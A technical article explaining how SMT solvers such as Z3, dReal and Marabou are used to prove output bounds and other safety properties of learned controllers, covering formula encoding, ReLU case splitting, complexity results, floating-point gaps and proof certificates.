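# Formal verification of safety properties of learned controllers using SMT solvers

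## Learned controllers and what an SMT solver decides

Formal verification of learned controllers uses mathematical proof to show that a control rule found by training or search stays within stated limits. A proof covers every input in a stated range, while trial runs cover only the inputs tested. Much of this work relies on SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula with arithmetic in it has a solution. The engineer writes the controller as a formula, adds the statement that the controller breaks one of the limits, and runs the solver to search for numbers that satisfy both. If no such numbers exist, the rule as written in the formula cannot break that limit.

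### Feedback control, by hand and by training

A room thermostat is an example of feedback control. It measures the air temperature, compares it with the chosen temperature (the setpoint), and turns the heating on when the room is too cold. The heating warms the air, which raises the next measurement, and that measurement determines whether the heating stays on. The controller is the rule that maps measurements to actions, and the controller and room together form the closed loop. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) writes the action as u = k(x), where x is the state of the system and the function k is the controller. Once k is chosen, no free input remains, and the present state determines the later ones. The proofs in this section concern k, and whether the room stays warm is a separate, harder question.

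Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues explain in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* that machine learning is attractive when no one has a usable mathematical description of a system or can work out the best rule for controlling it. A learning algorithm then tries actions, collects a numerical reward, and adjusts the rule. It can rarely visit every state, so it generalises from the states it has visited to the rest, with no guarantee that the result is safe there.

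The learned rule may be a neural network, which consists of layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 such networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks map distances, angles and speeds to turning advice. They take up less than 3 MB, while the lookup table they were meant to replace took up over 2 GB. The rule may also be a decision tree, which chooses an action through a chain of yes-or-no comparisons ("is the temperature above 60?"). VIPER (2018) extracts decision trees as control rules because trees are well suited to formal verification. The third kind of rule is a program in ordinary code. A search procedure or a language model writes the program, and a simulator scores it. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi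 and colleagues (2026) obtained readable Python functions this way.

Controllers written as readable code still need proof. Siboni and colleagues point out that inspection by hand does not scale, since one search run leaves dozens of candidates and each accepts effectively unlimited combinations of inputs. Testing scales but establishes less. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, and they call this insufficient for networks whose inputs vary continuously, because infinitely many untested values lie between any two tested ones. In practice, the best controller of Siboni and colleagues passed all 207 of its test inputs and still violated one of the properties the tests were checking. No finite number of passing tests can establish a claim about all inputs unless one also knows something about the controller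 between the samples. A solver can get that information from the controller's own formula.

### Satisfiability and the negated property

A logical formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. For example, "(a or b) and (not a or not c)", where each letter is either true or false, is satisfied by setting a and b to true and c to false. A SAT solver finds such assignments automatically, even for very large formulas. But it treats "x > 3" and "x < 2" as two unrelated letters, so it could set both to true even though no number satisfies both. An SMT solver rules this out by combining the Boolean search with a theory of arithmetic that captures what the statements mean, as de Moura and Bjørner describe in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*.

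Most SMT solvers work lazily. They replace each arithmetic statement with a true-or-false variable, and the SAT part searches for values that satisfy the formula's logical structure. A theory solver then checks whether the chosen equations and inequalities can hold together. If they can't, the solver adds a clause that forbids this combination, and the SAT part searches again. The loop ends when the theory solver finds numbers that satisfy the chosen constraints, or when no combination is left to try.

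What the engineer wants to know has the form "for every input in the range, the property holds". Solvers search for something that exists, so the engineer turns the claim round. It is false exactly when some input in the range breaks the property. The query, meaning the formula that goes to the solver, therefore joins three parts with "and":

- the controller, as equations that tie its output to its inputs;
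- the declared range, as limits on those inputs;
- the negation of the property.

An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how much each part of a query matters. They consider g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3·tanh(1 − x) + 3/2, in effect a tiny neural network (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function), and want to verify that it is never negative for x ≥ 0. The solver searches for an x with x ≥ 0 and g(x) < 0. No such x exists, so the property holds. Without the condition x ≥ 0, the query has a solution at x = −0.5, where g(x) is about −0.22.

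### One query on a cooling valve

Consider a controller that opens a cooling valve as a machine heats up:

u = 100 · clip((T − S)/(M − S), 0, 1) percent.

T is the measured temperature, S the setpoint at which cooling begins, and M the temperature limit at which the valve should be fully open. The function clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. With S = 50 and M = 80, a temperature of 65 gives 15/30 and opens the valve to 50 percent. At T = 45 the quotient is negative, so the valve stays shut. The declared ranges are T in [10, 100], S in [20, 80] and M in [70, 90]. The rule is simple enough for an engineer to have written, so it is a convenient stand-in for the programs that a search produces.

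Can u exceed 100? Testing at whole degrees would take 91 · 61 · 21 = 116,571 runs and say nothing about the values in between. The query names the quotient q and the clipped value r, and spells out clip as three cases:

```
10 ≤ T ≤ 100,   20 ≤ S ≤ 80,   70 ≤ M ≤ 90
q = (T − S)/(M − S)
(q < 0 and r = 0)  or  (0 ≤ q ≤ 1 and r = q)  or  (q > 1 and r = 1)
u = 100 · r
u > 100
```

The last two lines together require r > 1. Suppose the SAT part first picks the case q < 0. Then r = 0, which contradicts r > 1, so the solver rules the case out. In the middle case, r = q and q ≤ 1, which is also a contradiction. If q > 1, then r = 1, which again contradicts r > 1. No case remains, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that u ≤ 100 for every T, S and M in the declared range. Few properties are this easy to prove, because here the clip alone guarantees the bound, and the proof doesn't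 need the input limits or the formula for q.

If the program used max(q, 0) instead of the clip, nothing would cap the quotient from above. The formula would then be satisfiable, and the solver would return values that make it true, such as T = 90, S = 50 and M = 80, which give u ≈ 133. These values are a counterexample, a concrete input that breaks the property, and anyone can check them with a calculator. An "unsatisfiable" result is harder to check and depends on the solver being correct, so some solvers can also write out a proof for a separate program to verify.

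A counterexample shows that a network violates the property as written, but the property itself may be wrong. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict", the advice to stay on course, could ever be the worst option when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The solver found that it could for 35 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which may have been to turn.

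The solver may also return "unknown" or run until its time limit. Neither outcome shows whether a solution exists. The guide *Z3 API in Python* gives the example 2^x = 3, which has a solution near x = 1.585, but Z3 returns "unknown" because 2^x is not a polynomial. When Katz and colleagues tried to prove an upper limit on one of the scores their networks compute, they succeeded for 41 networks and ran out of time on 4. The limit may or may not hold for those 4, so counting them as passes would be a mistake.

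### Sound, complete and delta-complete

A verifier is sound if it proves only true properties. For an SMT solver, this means that it never returns "unsatisfiable" when a solution exists. Soundness alone is a weak requirement, since a program that always printed "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query of the kind it accepts.

Whether a solver can be complete depends on the arithmetic. In linear real arithmetic, formulas may add variables and multiply them by constants, and the simplex method (a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities) decides whether a set of such constraints has a solution. Products of variables make the problem much harder. The valve rule consists of straight-line pieces when S and M are fixed, but if they vary, its quotient is no longer linear. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) recall in *δ-Complete Decision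 Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* that no algorithm can decide every formula once formulas can include sine.

A delta-complete solver works on variables with bounded ranges and weakens the question by a small positive number δ that the user picks. It returns one of two answers. "Unsat" means that the formula has no solution, so the property holds. "δ-sat" means that the formula has a solution after a relaxation in which, for example, x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ. The original formula may just miss having a solution, so a reported failure can be spurious.

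The last condition in the valve query, u > 100, is an example. If r is between 0 and 1 and u = 100r, the condition has no solution, but u = 100 satisfies the relaxed inequality. Both "unsat" and "δ-sat" are therefore correct, and the solver may return either. Changing the condition to u > 100.01 with δ = 0.001 forces "unsat". Gao and colleagues defend the weaker answer, "δ-sat", by arguing that a system which a tiny perturbation makes unsafe can hardly count as safe in practice. That is a good argument about a collision, but a weaker one about a valve that is allowed to open fully and does.

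Three solvers come up repeatedly in work on controllers:

- **Z3** is a general-purpose solver from Microsoft Research, whose first version dates from 2007 according to de Moura, Bjørner and Wintersteiger (2016). It handles linear arithmetic and polynomials, over the integers and reals of mathematics, which differ from a computer's rounded numbers. Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, a page of the Z3 guide, warns that on nonlinear real formulas Z3 is not complete and may return "unknown" or loop.
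- **dReal** is a delta-complete solver for nonlinear functions over the reals. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) adds that it produces proofs which other software can check.
- **Marabou** specialises in neural networks. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe its core procedure as sound and complete for linear and piecewise-linear constraints, the latter being functions made of straight pieces, such as clip. For the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh it starts from an approximation and refines it where a candidate solution turns out to be false.

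Learned controllers can also be verified without SMT. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, argue that SMT methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. Their tutorial presents a verifier that encloses the controller's output between linear bounds and splits the input range wherever the bounds are too loose. They have a tool to promote, but the scaling problem is real and has been evident since the start of the field's short history.

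### From the cart-pole to machine-written programs

In 2015 Scheibler and colleagues used the solver iSAT3 to check which states a cart and pole could reach within a given number of time steps when a trained neural network moved the cart to balance the pole. When they wrote the problem as ordinary constraints, the solver exceeded the 900-second limit at four steps, even on the simpler of their two properties. After they built special routines for the network and the physics into the solver, it handled 500 steps in 75 seconds, though they conceded that it could verify only very basic safety properties. Two years later Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which extends the simplex method to networks built from the function max(0, x). On eight simple queries about two of the aircraft networks, each with 300 such units, Z3 solved none within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight, the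 slowest in 93 seconds. The Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete, but for speed the program ran it in floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors void the strict guarantee. Marabou began as a re-implementation of Reluplex and has since replaced its central procedure with a faster one. General-purpose solvers are also used on controllers that are short programs. In 2026 Siboni and colleagues ran Z3 on 174 Python controllers that a language model had written for steel rolling.

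## Turning a controller into a formula

Before Z3 can prove anything about a Python function, a person or a translation program has to restate the function as conditions on its inputs and output. Code runs in steps, while all the conditions in a formula hold at once, so the translation has to remove the order. The usual method gives a variable a new name each time the code changes it. The line "u = u + 5", which no number satisfies as an equation, becomes u2 = u1 + 5. A loop that always runs eight times becomes eight copies of its body, but a loop with no fixed limit has no finite formula of this kind.

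### Branches, clips and decision trees

SMT solvers accept conditional terms, written ite(c, a, b) for "if-then-else". Such a term equals a where the condition c holds and b everywhere else. The common building blocks of a control program reduce to it:

```
max(a, b)      =  ite(a ≥ b, a, b)
min(a, b)      =  ite(a ≤ b, a, b)
clip(q, 0, 1)  =  ite(q < 0, 0, ite(q > 1, 1, q))
```

An if/else statement needs one conditional term for each variable that either branch changes. For example, "if T > 90: u = 100" has no else branch, so u keeps its old value when the condition is false, and the formula is u2 = ite(T > 90, 100, u1).

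A decision tree is a nest of such statements, but it also has a flatter form with one line for each path from the root to a leaf. Suppose a tree sets a cooling valve from the temperature T and its rate of rise R:

```
   (T ≤ 60 and u = 0)
or (T > 60 and R ≤ 2 and u = 50)
or (T > 60 and R > 2 and u = 100)
```

The formula has one line for each leaf of the tree, and exactly one line holds for any input because the input follows only one branch at each fork. Every condition in the formula is linear, so bounding the output of a tree with a thousand leaves takes at most a thousand small linear problems, which is very little work for a solver.

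### ReLU units

The weighted sums in a neural network are linear equations already. What remains is the nonlinear function after each sum, which in many networks is max(0, p), known as the rectified linear unit or ReLU. A unit with input p and output h contributes two linear cases:

```
(p ≥ 0 and h = p)  or  (p ≤ 0 and h = 0)
```

The unit is active in the left-hand case and inactive in the other. At p = 0 both cases hold and give the same output. Mixed-integer solvers, which optimise over linear constraints with some whole-number variables, use a different encoding. A variable that is either 0 or 1 selects the case, and a large constant switches off the constraints of the other case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that a large enough constant is certain to exist only if the query bounds every input.

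A network with one input and two units is small enough to write out in full. It computes u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) for x in [0, 2], and the claim is that u stays between 0 and 1:

```
0 ≤ x ≤ 2
p1 = x
p2 = x − 1
(p1 ≥ 0 and h1 = p1)  or  (p1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0)
(p2 ≥ 0 and h2 = p2)  or  (p2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0)
u = h1 − h2
u < 0  or  u > 1
```

Two cases for each of two units make four combinations, few enough to work through by hand.

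A network can be translated into a formula without understanding what it computes. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a network with three ReLU units that computes the larger of two numbers exactly, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). A second network of the same shape, with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Presumably it also approximates the maximum, though this isn't clear from its weights. The same mechanical procedure translates both networks into formulas, and the solver can then determine how far the second network's output strays from the true maximum.

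### Putting off the case splits

Each ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged, so a network with n units has up to 2^n combinations of cases. Each combination is an ordinary linear problem that the simplex method decides quickly, but one aircraft network has 300 units and therefore up to 2^300 combinations, about 2·10^90. If the units are encoded as conditional terms, a general-purpose solver has to enumerate cases, and Katz and colleagues observed that this makes the approach practical only for very small networks.

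The Reluplex algorithm avoids most of the enumeration by letting a candidate solution temporarily break the ReLU rule. Similarly, the simplex method keeps all the equations satisfied while it corrects, one at a time, variables whose values lie outside their limits. Reluplex corrects ReLU violations in the same way.

The paper's example is a network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the question is whether y can lie in [0.5, 1] when x lies in [0, 1]. As before, p1 and p2 are the inputs of the two ReLU units, and h1 and h2 are their outputs.

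1. Every variable starts at 0. The output y is below its lower limit, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. Because y = h1 + h2, something on the right has to rise as well, and the algorithm sets h1 to 0.5.
3. The first unit now has input 0 and output 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule. The algorithm raises p1 to 0.5.
4. Because p1 = x and p2 = −x, this moves x to 0.5 and p2 to −0.5. The second unit's output is still 0, which is correct for a negative input.

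All the constraints now hold, and x = 0.5 is a solution. The algorithm found it without splitting on either unit.

Repairs can also repeat in a cycle, so Reluplex counts them. After repairing the same unit five times, it splits the problem into a branch with p ≥ 0 and a branch with p ≤ 0. It also tightens the bounds on the variables as it runs. If the lower bound of p rises above zero, the unit is active in every remaining solution and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled the rest. When the bounds contradict each other, the algorithm finds the split that caused the conflict and discards that split and all later ones.

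Verification still takes a lot of computation, even after this large reduction. Katz and colleagues proved the score limit on 41 networks, which took Reluplex about 1.5 million splits and 394,517 seconds in total, an average of about 2.7 hours per network.

Marabou follows the same plan, using a linear programming solver. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. The verifier starts with only the linear constraints. If these have no solution, neither does the full query. If the solver finds a solution that also obeys every ReLU rule, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier picks one unit, splits it into its active and inactive cases, and solves both. An extra variable a = h − p lets the verifier split by setting a bound instead of adding an equation. The upper limit of 0 applies to a in the active case and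 to h in the inactive case.

### What the NP-completeness result says

Katz and colleagues also argued that a better algorithm is unlikely to remove the exponential worst case, because deciding whether some input in the range leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. Unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, which few researchers expect, every complete solver will need more than polynomial time on some networks.

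ReLU units can compute logical operations. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one is 1, and 0 when none is. Units like this can represent any formula a SAT solver might receive, so a fast method for verifying networks would also be a fast method for SAT.

Sälzer and Lange accepted the result but found flaws in the proof. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to force each of them close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues did this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, where ε is a small number. But x = 0.5 makes that sum 0, which the requirement allows. The other half of the proof guesses an input and runs it through the network, but it did not ensure that the input has a short enough description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which case each unit is in, which leaves a linear problem that can be solved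 in polynomial time.

Their repaired theorem is also stronger. The problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and even when the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. Making a controller shallower therefore doesn't guarantee that verification is tractable, but limiting the number of ReLU units does, because the problem takes polynomial time for any fixed number of units. Verifying a controller with ten units never requires solving more than 1,024 linear problems. For larger networks, the theorem covers only the worst case at each size, so it doesn't establish how hard a particular network with 300 units is to verify.

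### Smooth functions

A finite set of straight pieces can't represent tanh, the exponential function or sine exactly. One way to handle these functions is interval solving, which dReal uses. iSAT3 pioneered this method, according to *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (2018). The solver keeps a range for each variable and uses those ranges to bound every expression. If the bounds rule out a violation, it discards the region. Otherwise, it splits the region in two and checks each half.

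The function g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3·tanh(1 − x) + 3/2, which Edwards and colleagues proved non-negative for x ≥ 0, shows the procedure at work on [0, 2]:

| Range of x | Lower limit on g | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | −1.75 | cut in two |
| [1, 2] | 0.54 | no violation |
| [0, 1] | −0.78 | cut in two |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.11 | no violation |
| [0, 0.5] | −0.02 | cut in two |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.36 | no violation |
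| [0, 0.25] | 0.12 | no violation |

The early limits are poor because the calculation lets the two tanh terms take their worst values at different x. Smaller ranges reduce this error because each term varies less within them. The single input here needed four final pieces, but cutting each of a controller's five inputs into four would produce 4^5 = 1,024 pieces.

If g touched zero exactly, rounding in the computed bounds could make the solver keep subdividing the region around that point forever, which is why Gao and colleagues allow a tolerance δ. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (2026) points out that this relaxation also drops every condition of the form "not equal to 0". The solver can therefore return "δ-sat" at a point where a denominator is zero, even if the formula assumes it is non-zero. Requiring the denominator's absolute value to be at least 0.01 can prevent this, provided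 δ is smaller than 0.01.

The alternative is to replace the curve with straight pieces and a bounded error: h = f(p) + e, where f is piecewise linear and |e| stays below a known limit. The new formula allows every behaviour of the network and some others, so a proof also holds for the network, but a counterexample may be spurious. Using more pieces reduces the error but adds cases to check. In *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) give more pieces to the units that most affect the error at the output. On networks with 20 to 22,000 parameters, this gave consistently narrower output bounds than an equal allocation, in roughly the same total time. They used a mixed-integer solver, but they also prove that any piecewise-linear function is a weighted sum of ReLU units, so verifiers for ReLU networks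 can also be used. They note that up to five pieces approximate tanh and sigmoid well. The optimisation is more useful for networks that learn the shape of their curves during training.

### Linear, polynomial and transcendental arithmetic

The functions in a controller determine what kind of answer a solver can promise.

| Arithmetic | Where it comes from | Can an algorithm decide every query? | Cost |
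|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with cases | trees, clips, ReLU networks | yes | polynomial for one combination of cases, NP-complete overall |
| Polynomial | products and quotients of measurements | yes | doubly exponential in the number of variables for the classic general method |
| With exp, tanh or sigmoid | smooth networks | open problem | solvers approximate |
| With sine over an unbounded range | angles, oscillations | no | δ-complete solving on bounded ranges only |

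Quotients can be treated as polynomial constraints because a solver can multiply out the denominator. The valve rule's q = (T − S)/(M − S) becomes q·(M − S) = T − S, which contains a product of two unknowns, and the case M = S needs separate treatment. A controller that looks simple to an engineer can therefore be in a harder class than a ReLU network with hundreds of units, though its few variables usually keep the query manageable.

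The function tanh(x) = 1 − 2/(e^(2x) + 1) contains an exponential, which leads to an open problem. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that a verification algorithm for all networks with tanh, sigmoid and ReLU units exists if and only if a decision algorithm exists for real arithmetic with the exponential function. Nobody knows whether one does. *Verisig* (2018) shows that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer are decidable under mild assumptions, and that deeper ones are decidable up to a tolerance δ if the network is rewritten as a system of differential equations with discrete jumps. An engineer who plans to verify a controller therefore has good reason to train it with ReLU units.

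### What the formula leaves out

The formulas so far use real numbers, but controllers compute with rounded ones. Suppose a controller adds two terms, one at most 0.1 and the other at most 0.2. Z3 will prove that the sum never exceeds 0.3. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which exceeds the proved bound.

Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which equals 0 in double precision when evaluated from left to right and 1 when the subtraction is done first. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. *TAO* (2025) lists reordered sums, merged operations and varying schedules among the reasons the same network can return different outputs for the same input.

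Researchers have exploited this gap. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a trained network and a complete verifier and efficiently searched for inputs that contradict the verifier's robustness results. Szász and colleagues constructed networks that behave well as mathematical functions but badly in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. They stress that more precise arithmetic inside the verifier would not have helped, because it only describes the ideal network more exactly.

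People found these failures by deliberately searching for them. In a small controller that runs its operations in a fixed order, rounding errors are usually far smaller than the sensor noise, and they matter mainly where a property holds with no room to spare or an input sits on a switching threshold. In many such cases, one can guarantee a limit of 0.3 in the code by proving a limit slightly below 0.3 over the reals. Where no such margin is possible, a final clip enforces the limit, because min and max return one of their arguments without rounding it. The valve's limit of 100 percent still holds in the code because the clipped value r is at most 1, so the computed product 100 · r can't exceed 100.

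SMT solvers can also reason about floating-point numbers directly. The encoding usually turns each operation into a circuit of true-or-false variables, one for each bit, and these circuits are large. Multiplying two double-precision numbers involves 53 · 53 = 2,809 products of single bits. One of the aircraft networks has 13,000 weights, which makes more than 36 million such products before any simplification, and the simplex method can't handle them. The encoding also fixes one order of operations, so a proof doesn't cover hardware that changes the order. Szász and colleagues argue that soundness is significantly harder to compute for the deployed network than for the ideal one. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding error has a known bound. A bit-precise proof may well be practical for a program of a dozen lines.

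Rounding at least has a formula. Other things in ordinary code may have none:

- **Array operations** translate if the length is fixed. The mean of eight readings is a sum of eight variables divided by 8, but a buffer that grows during operation has no single formula. Sorting eight readings is possible in principle and allows 40,320 orders.
- **Library calls** hide their code from the translator. A cautious translator replaces the result of a call with a free variable, restricted only by what is certain about the function. A proof then covers every value the call could return, and a counterexample may rest on a value it never returns.
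- **Exceptions** end the program without an output. A formula that defines u for every input has no counterpart for this, so a proof of u ≤ 100 says nothing about runs that crash. Division by zero is one example, since Python stops with an error and the solver carries on.

Translation can also distort the property, especially if one tool checks the controller and another checks the system around it. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues note in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) that earlier work joined the two proofs with pen and paper, so no program checked that both used the same property. Their language, Vehicle, removes this source of error by compiling a single specification into queries for Marabou and definitions for four theorem provers. The proof still does not cover the floating-point code that runs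 on the device.

### Proof certificates

An "unsatisfiable" answer may be wrong if the solver has a bug or, like Reluplex, uses floating-point arithmetic. Some solvers also output a proof, called a certificate, that a much smaller program can use to check the answer.

A certificate that a set of linear constraints has no solution is a list of multipliers. Isac and colleagues use a toy network whose output is y = h2 + 2·h3, where h2 and h3 come from ReLU units, and ask whether y can be −1 or less. Adding h2 ≥ 0 to twice h3 ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 0, which contradicts y ≤ −1, so the proof consists essentially of the multipliers 1 and 2. By Farkas's lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, lists what the checker must confirm once every constraint is written as an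 "at most" inequality: no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel out, and what remains is the false claim that 0 is at most some negative number. If the checker does this in exact fractions, it won't accept an invalid certificate caused by rounding errors in the solver.

Case splits turn the certificate into a tree. Each fork records a split on one unit, and each leaf holds the multipliers that prove its combination of cases impossible. The checker confirms that each fork covers both cases and then verifies every leaf. These trees can become huge, partly because the verifier also stores a proof for every bound it tightened through a ReLU rule, whether or not the final argument needs it.

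Isac and colleagues shrink the proofs by working backwards from the contradiction at each leaf. They trace which tightened limits the contradiction relies on and delete the rest. Then they remove any of the remaining limits that can go without losing the contradiction. For example, if a leaf's constraints add up to "0 ≤ −2", they can remove a limit that contributes only 1 to that total, because the result is still a contradiction. Across six sets of benchmarks, their best method cut proof size by 37 to 82 percent and checking time by 30 to 88 percent, while verification took 7 to 20 percent longer.

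On the aircraft networks, the gain produced proofs for queries that previously had none. With 16 GB of memory, the original version proved 82 of 180 queries and ran out of memory on 57. Tracing the dependencies alone eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of proofs to 107, although 29 queries now hit the five-hour limit. On one query, the certificate failed its check in some of the runs that finished. The researchers suspect numerical instability in the verifier, which is the kind of fault certificates are meant to catch.

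A certificate lets a checker confirm the solver's proof, but it doesn't show that the translation is right, because the checker receives the same formula as the solver and not the controller itself. If a translator drops a branch of the program, the solver can prove a bound for the program without that branch. The checker will correctly accept that proof, even if the real controller breaks the bound every time it takes the missing branch.

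## Proving output bounds and non-negativity

Once an engineer has a faithful formula for the controller, limits on its output are a natural first property to prove, because a valve can't open beyond 100 percent and many pumps can't run backwards.

### Fixed limits and limits that depend on the input

Let k be the controller and D the declared range. An output bound with fixed limits L and U is the claim

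```
for every x in D:   L ≤ k(x) ≤ U
```

Non-negativity is the lower half of this claim with L = 0. In the more general form, the limits are themselves functions of the input:

```
for every x in D:   L(x) ≤ k(x) ≤ U(x)
```

Suppose a pump removes u litres per control step from a tank that holds V litres, with V in [0, 100]. The pump can move at most 20 litres in a step, so one property is 0 ≤ u ≤ 20. It also can't remove more than the tank holds, so another is u ≤ V. The rule u = min(0.4·V + 3, 20) satisfies the first property for every V but violates the second when the tank is nearly empty, for example at V = 2, where u = 3.8.

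The query combines the controller and the declared range with the condition "u < L(x) or u > U(x)". If the limits are linear in the inputs, so is this condition, and the arithmetic is no harder than with fixed limits. Daggitt and colleagues give an example in which a network steers a car in a crosswind. The network takes the current and previous readings of the car's position, x0 and x1, and returns a change in velocity, k(x). Their proof that the car stays on the road requires |k(x) + 2·x0 − x1| < 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The output must therefore stay within 1.25 of x1 − 2·x0, so its limits change with the readings.

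Some verifiers accept conditions only on the outputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test problem about an aircraft-taxiing controller whose designers worked around this limit. They added a connection that copies the inputs into the output layer, followed by a linear layer that compares them with the outputs. For the pump, the extra output would be d = V − u, and the property u ≤ V would become d ≥ 0.

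Both properties concern a single run of the controller, so the query needs one copy of the formula and no model of the tank. Proving a monotone response means comparing two runs, which takes two copies and raises the worst case for an aircraft network from 2^300 combinations to 2^600. Katz and colleagues tried one two-copy property, that similar inputs anywhere in the range produce similar outputs, and could prove it only on small networks. Output bounds therefore usually take the least computation to check.

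### Interval analysis on the two-unit network

Many bounds don't need a solver at all. Interval analysis is the range computation that interval solvers repeat on each piece of the input, and a single pass of it is often enough. For the network u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) with x in [0, 2], where h1 and h2 are the outputs of the two units, it gives:

```
x                     in [0, 2]
h1 = ReLU(x)          in [0, 2]
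x − 1                 in [−1, 1]
h2 = ReLU(x − 1)      in [0, 1]
u  = h1 − h2          in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]
```

The ranges for h1 and h2 are exact, but the last line introduces an error. An output of −1 would require h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, but h1 = 0 only at x = 0, and h2 = 1 only at x = 2. Interval analysis ignores the fact that both units depend on the same x, so it can't prove that u is non-negative.

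A solver keeps the equations, so x remains the same number in both places. The first unit's input is never negative, which means that h1 = x throughout. Only the second unit has two cases:

- If x ≤ 1, then h2 = 0 and u = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x ≥ 1, then h2 = x − 1 and u = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Neither case allows u < 0 or u > 1, so the query has no solution. The output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so [0, 1] is the exact range.

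Splitting the input range lets interval analysis prove that u ≥ 0, but not that u ≤ 1. One cut at x = 1 is enough for non-negativity, because the computed range of u is then [0, 1] for x in [0, 1] and [0, 2] for x in [1, 2]. For a piece of width w between x = 1 and x = 2, the computed range is [1 − w, 1 + w]. Its upper end is above 1 for any positive w, so no finite number of cuts proves u ≤ 1. Proving u ≤ 1.01 takes 100 pieces between x = 1 and x = 2.

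Many current verifiers use a method that lies between intervals and case splits. They bound each unit by straight lines in x instead of by two numbers. On [0, 2], the second unit's output lies below the line x/2 and above the line x − 1. Subtracting these lines from h1 = x gives

```
u ≥ x − x/2     = x/2  ≥ 0
u ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1
```

This proves both limits without any case split. The choice of the lower line matters because the line 0 is also valid but gives only u ≤ 2. The alpha-beta-CROWN verifier therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent and splits cases where the lines leave a gap.

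### Where intervals are enough

Interval analysis returns the exact range when the operations are continuous and each input occurs only once in the formula, because there are then no repeated occurrences for it to treat as independent. It also works when the required bounds are much wider than the output range. If the computed range is [−1, 2] and the actuator accepts anything from −10 to 10, a single pass completes the proof and takes about as much computation as running the controller twice. A decision tree with a fixed action at each leaf needs even less computation, because the smallest and largest leaf values already bound the output.

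Interval analysis fails more often when a limit depends on the input. For example, the pump rule u = min(0.5·V, 20) never removes more than half of what remains. With V in [0, 100], intervals give u in [0, 20] and V − u in [−20, 100], which doesn't prove that V − u is non-negative. The proof is short if it uses the relation between u and V, since u ≤ 0.5·V implies V − u ≥ 0.5·V ≥ 0. The same problem arises in any controller that subtracts two quantities computed from the same measurement, as nearly every trained network does. It makes sense to try intervals first, then linear bounds, and then case splits on whatever remains unproved.

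An engineer can find an unknown output limit by asking the solver a series of yes-or-no questions. For the two-unit network, the search starts from the interval [−1, 2]. The engineer first asks whether u can exceed 0.5, then asks about 1.25 if it can or −0.25 if it can't. Each query halves the interval, so nine queries determine the largest output to within 0.01.

### Learned bounds and imposed bounds

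So far the bounds have followed from the weights or constants that training or search produced. Engineers can also impose a bound with a few lines of code around the learned part, whose raw output is z here:

- **A final clip** computes u = min(max(z, L), U).
- **A scaled tanh** computes, for example, u = 50 + 50·tanh(z), which stays between 0 and 100 because tanh stays between −1 and 1.
- **A filter on allowed actions** deletes the forbidden actions from a list and picks the best-scoring one that is left. It needs a fallback in case nothing is left, and a solver can check whether any input in the declared range leads to that case.

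Replacing z with an unconstrained variable and rerunning the query shows whether a bound is imposed or learned. If the solver still returns "unsatisfiable", the proof doesn't depend on the learned part and would also hold for a network with random weights.

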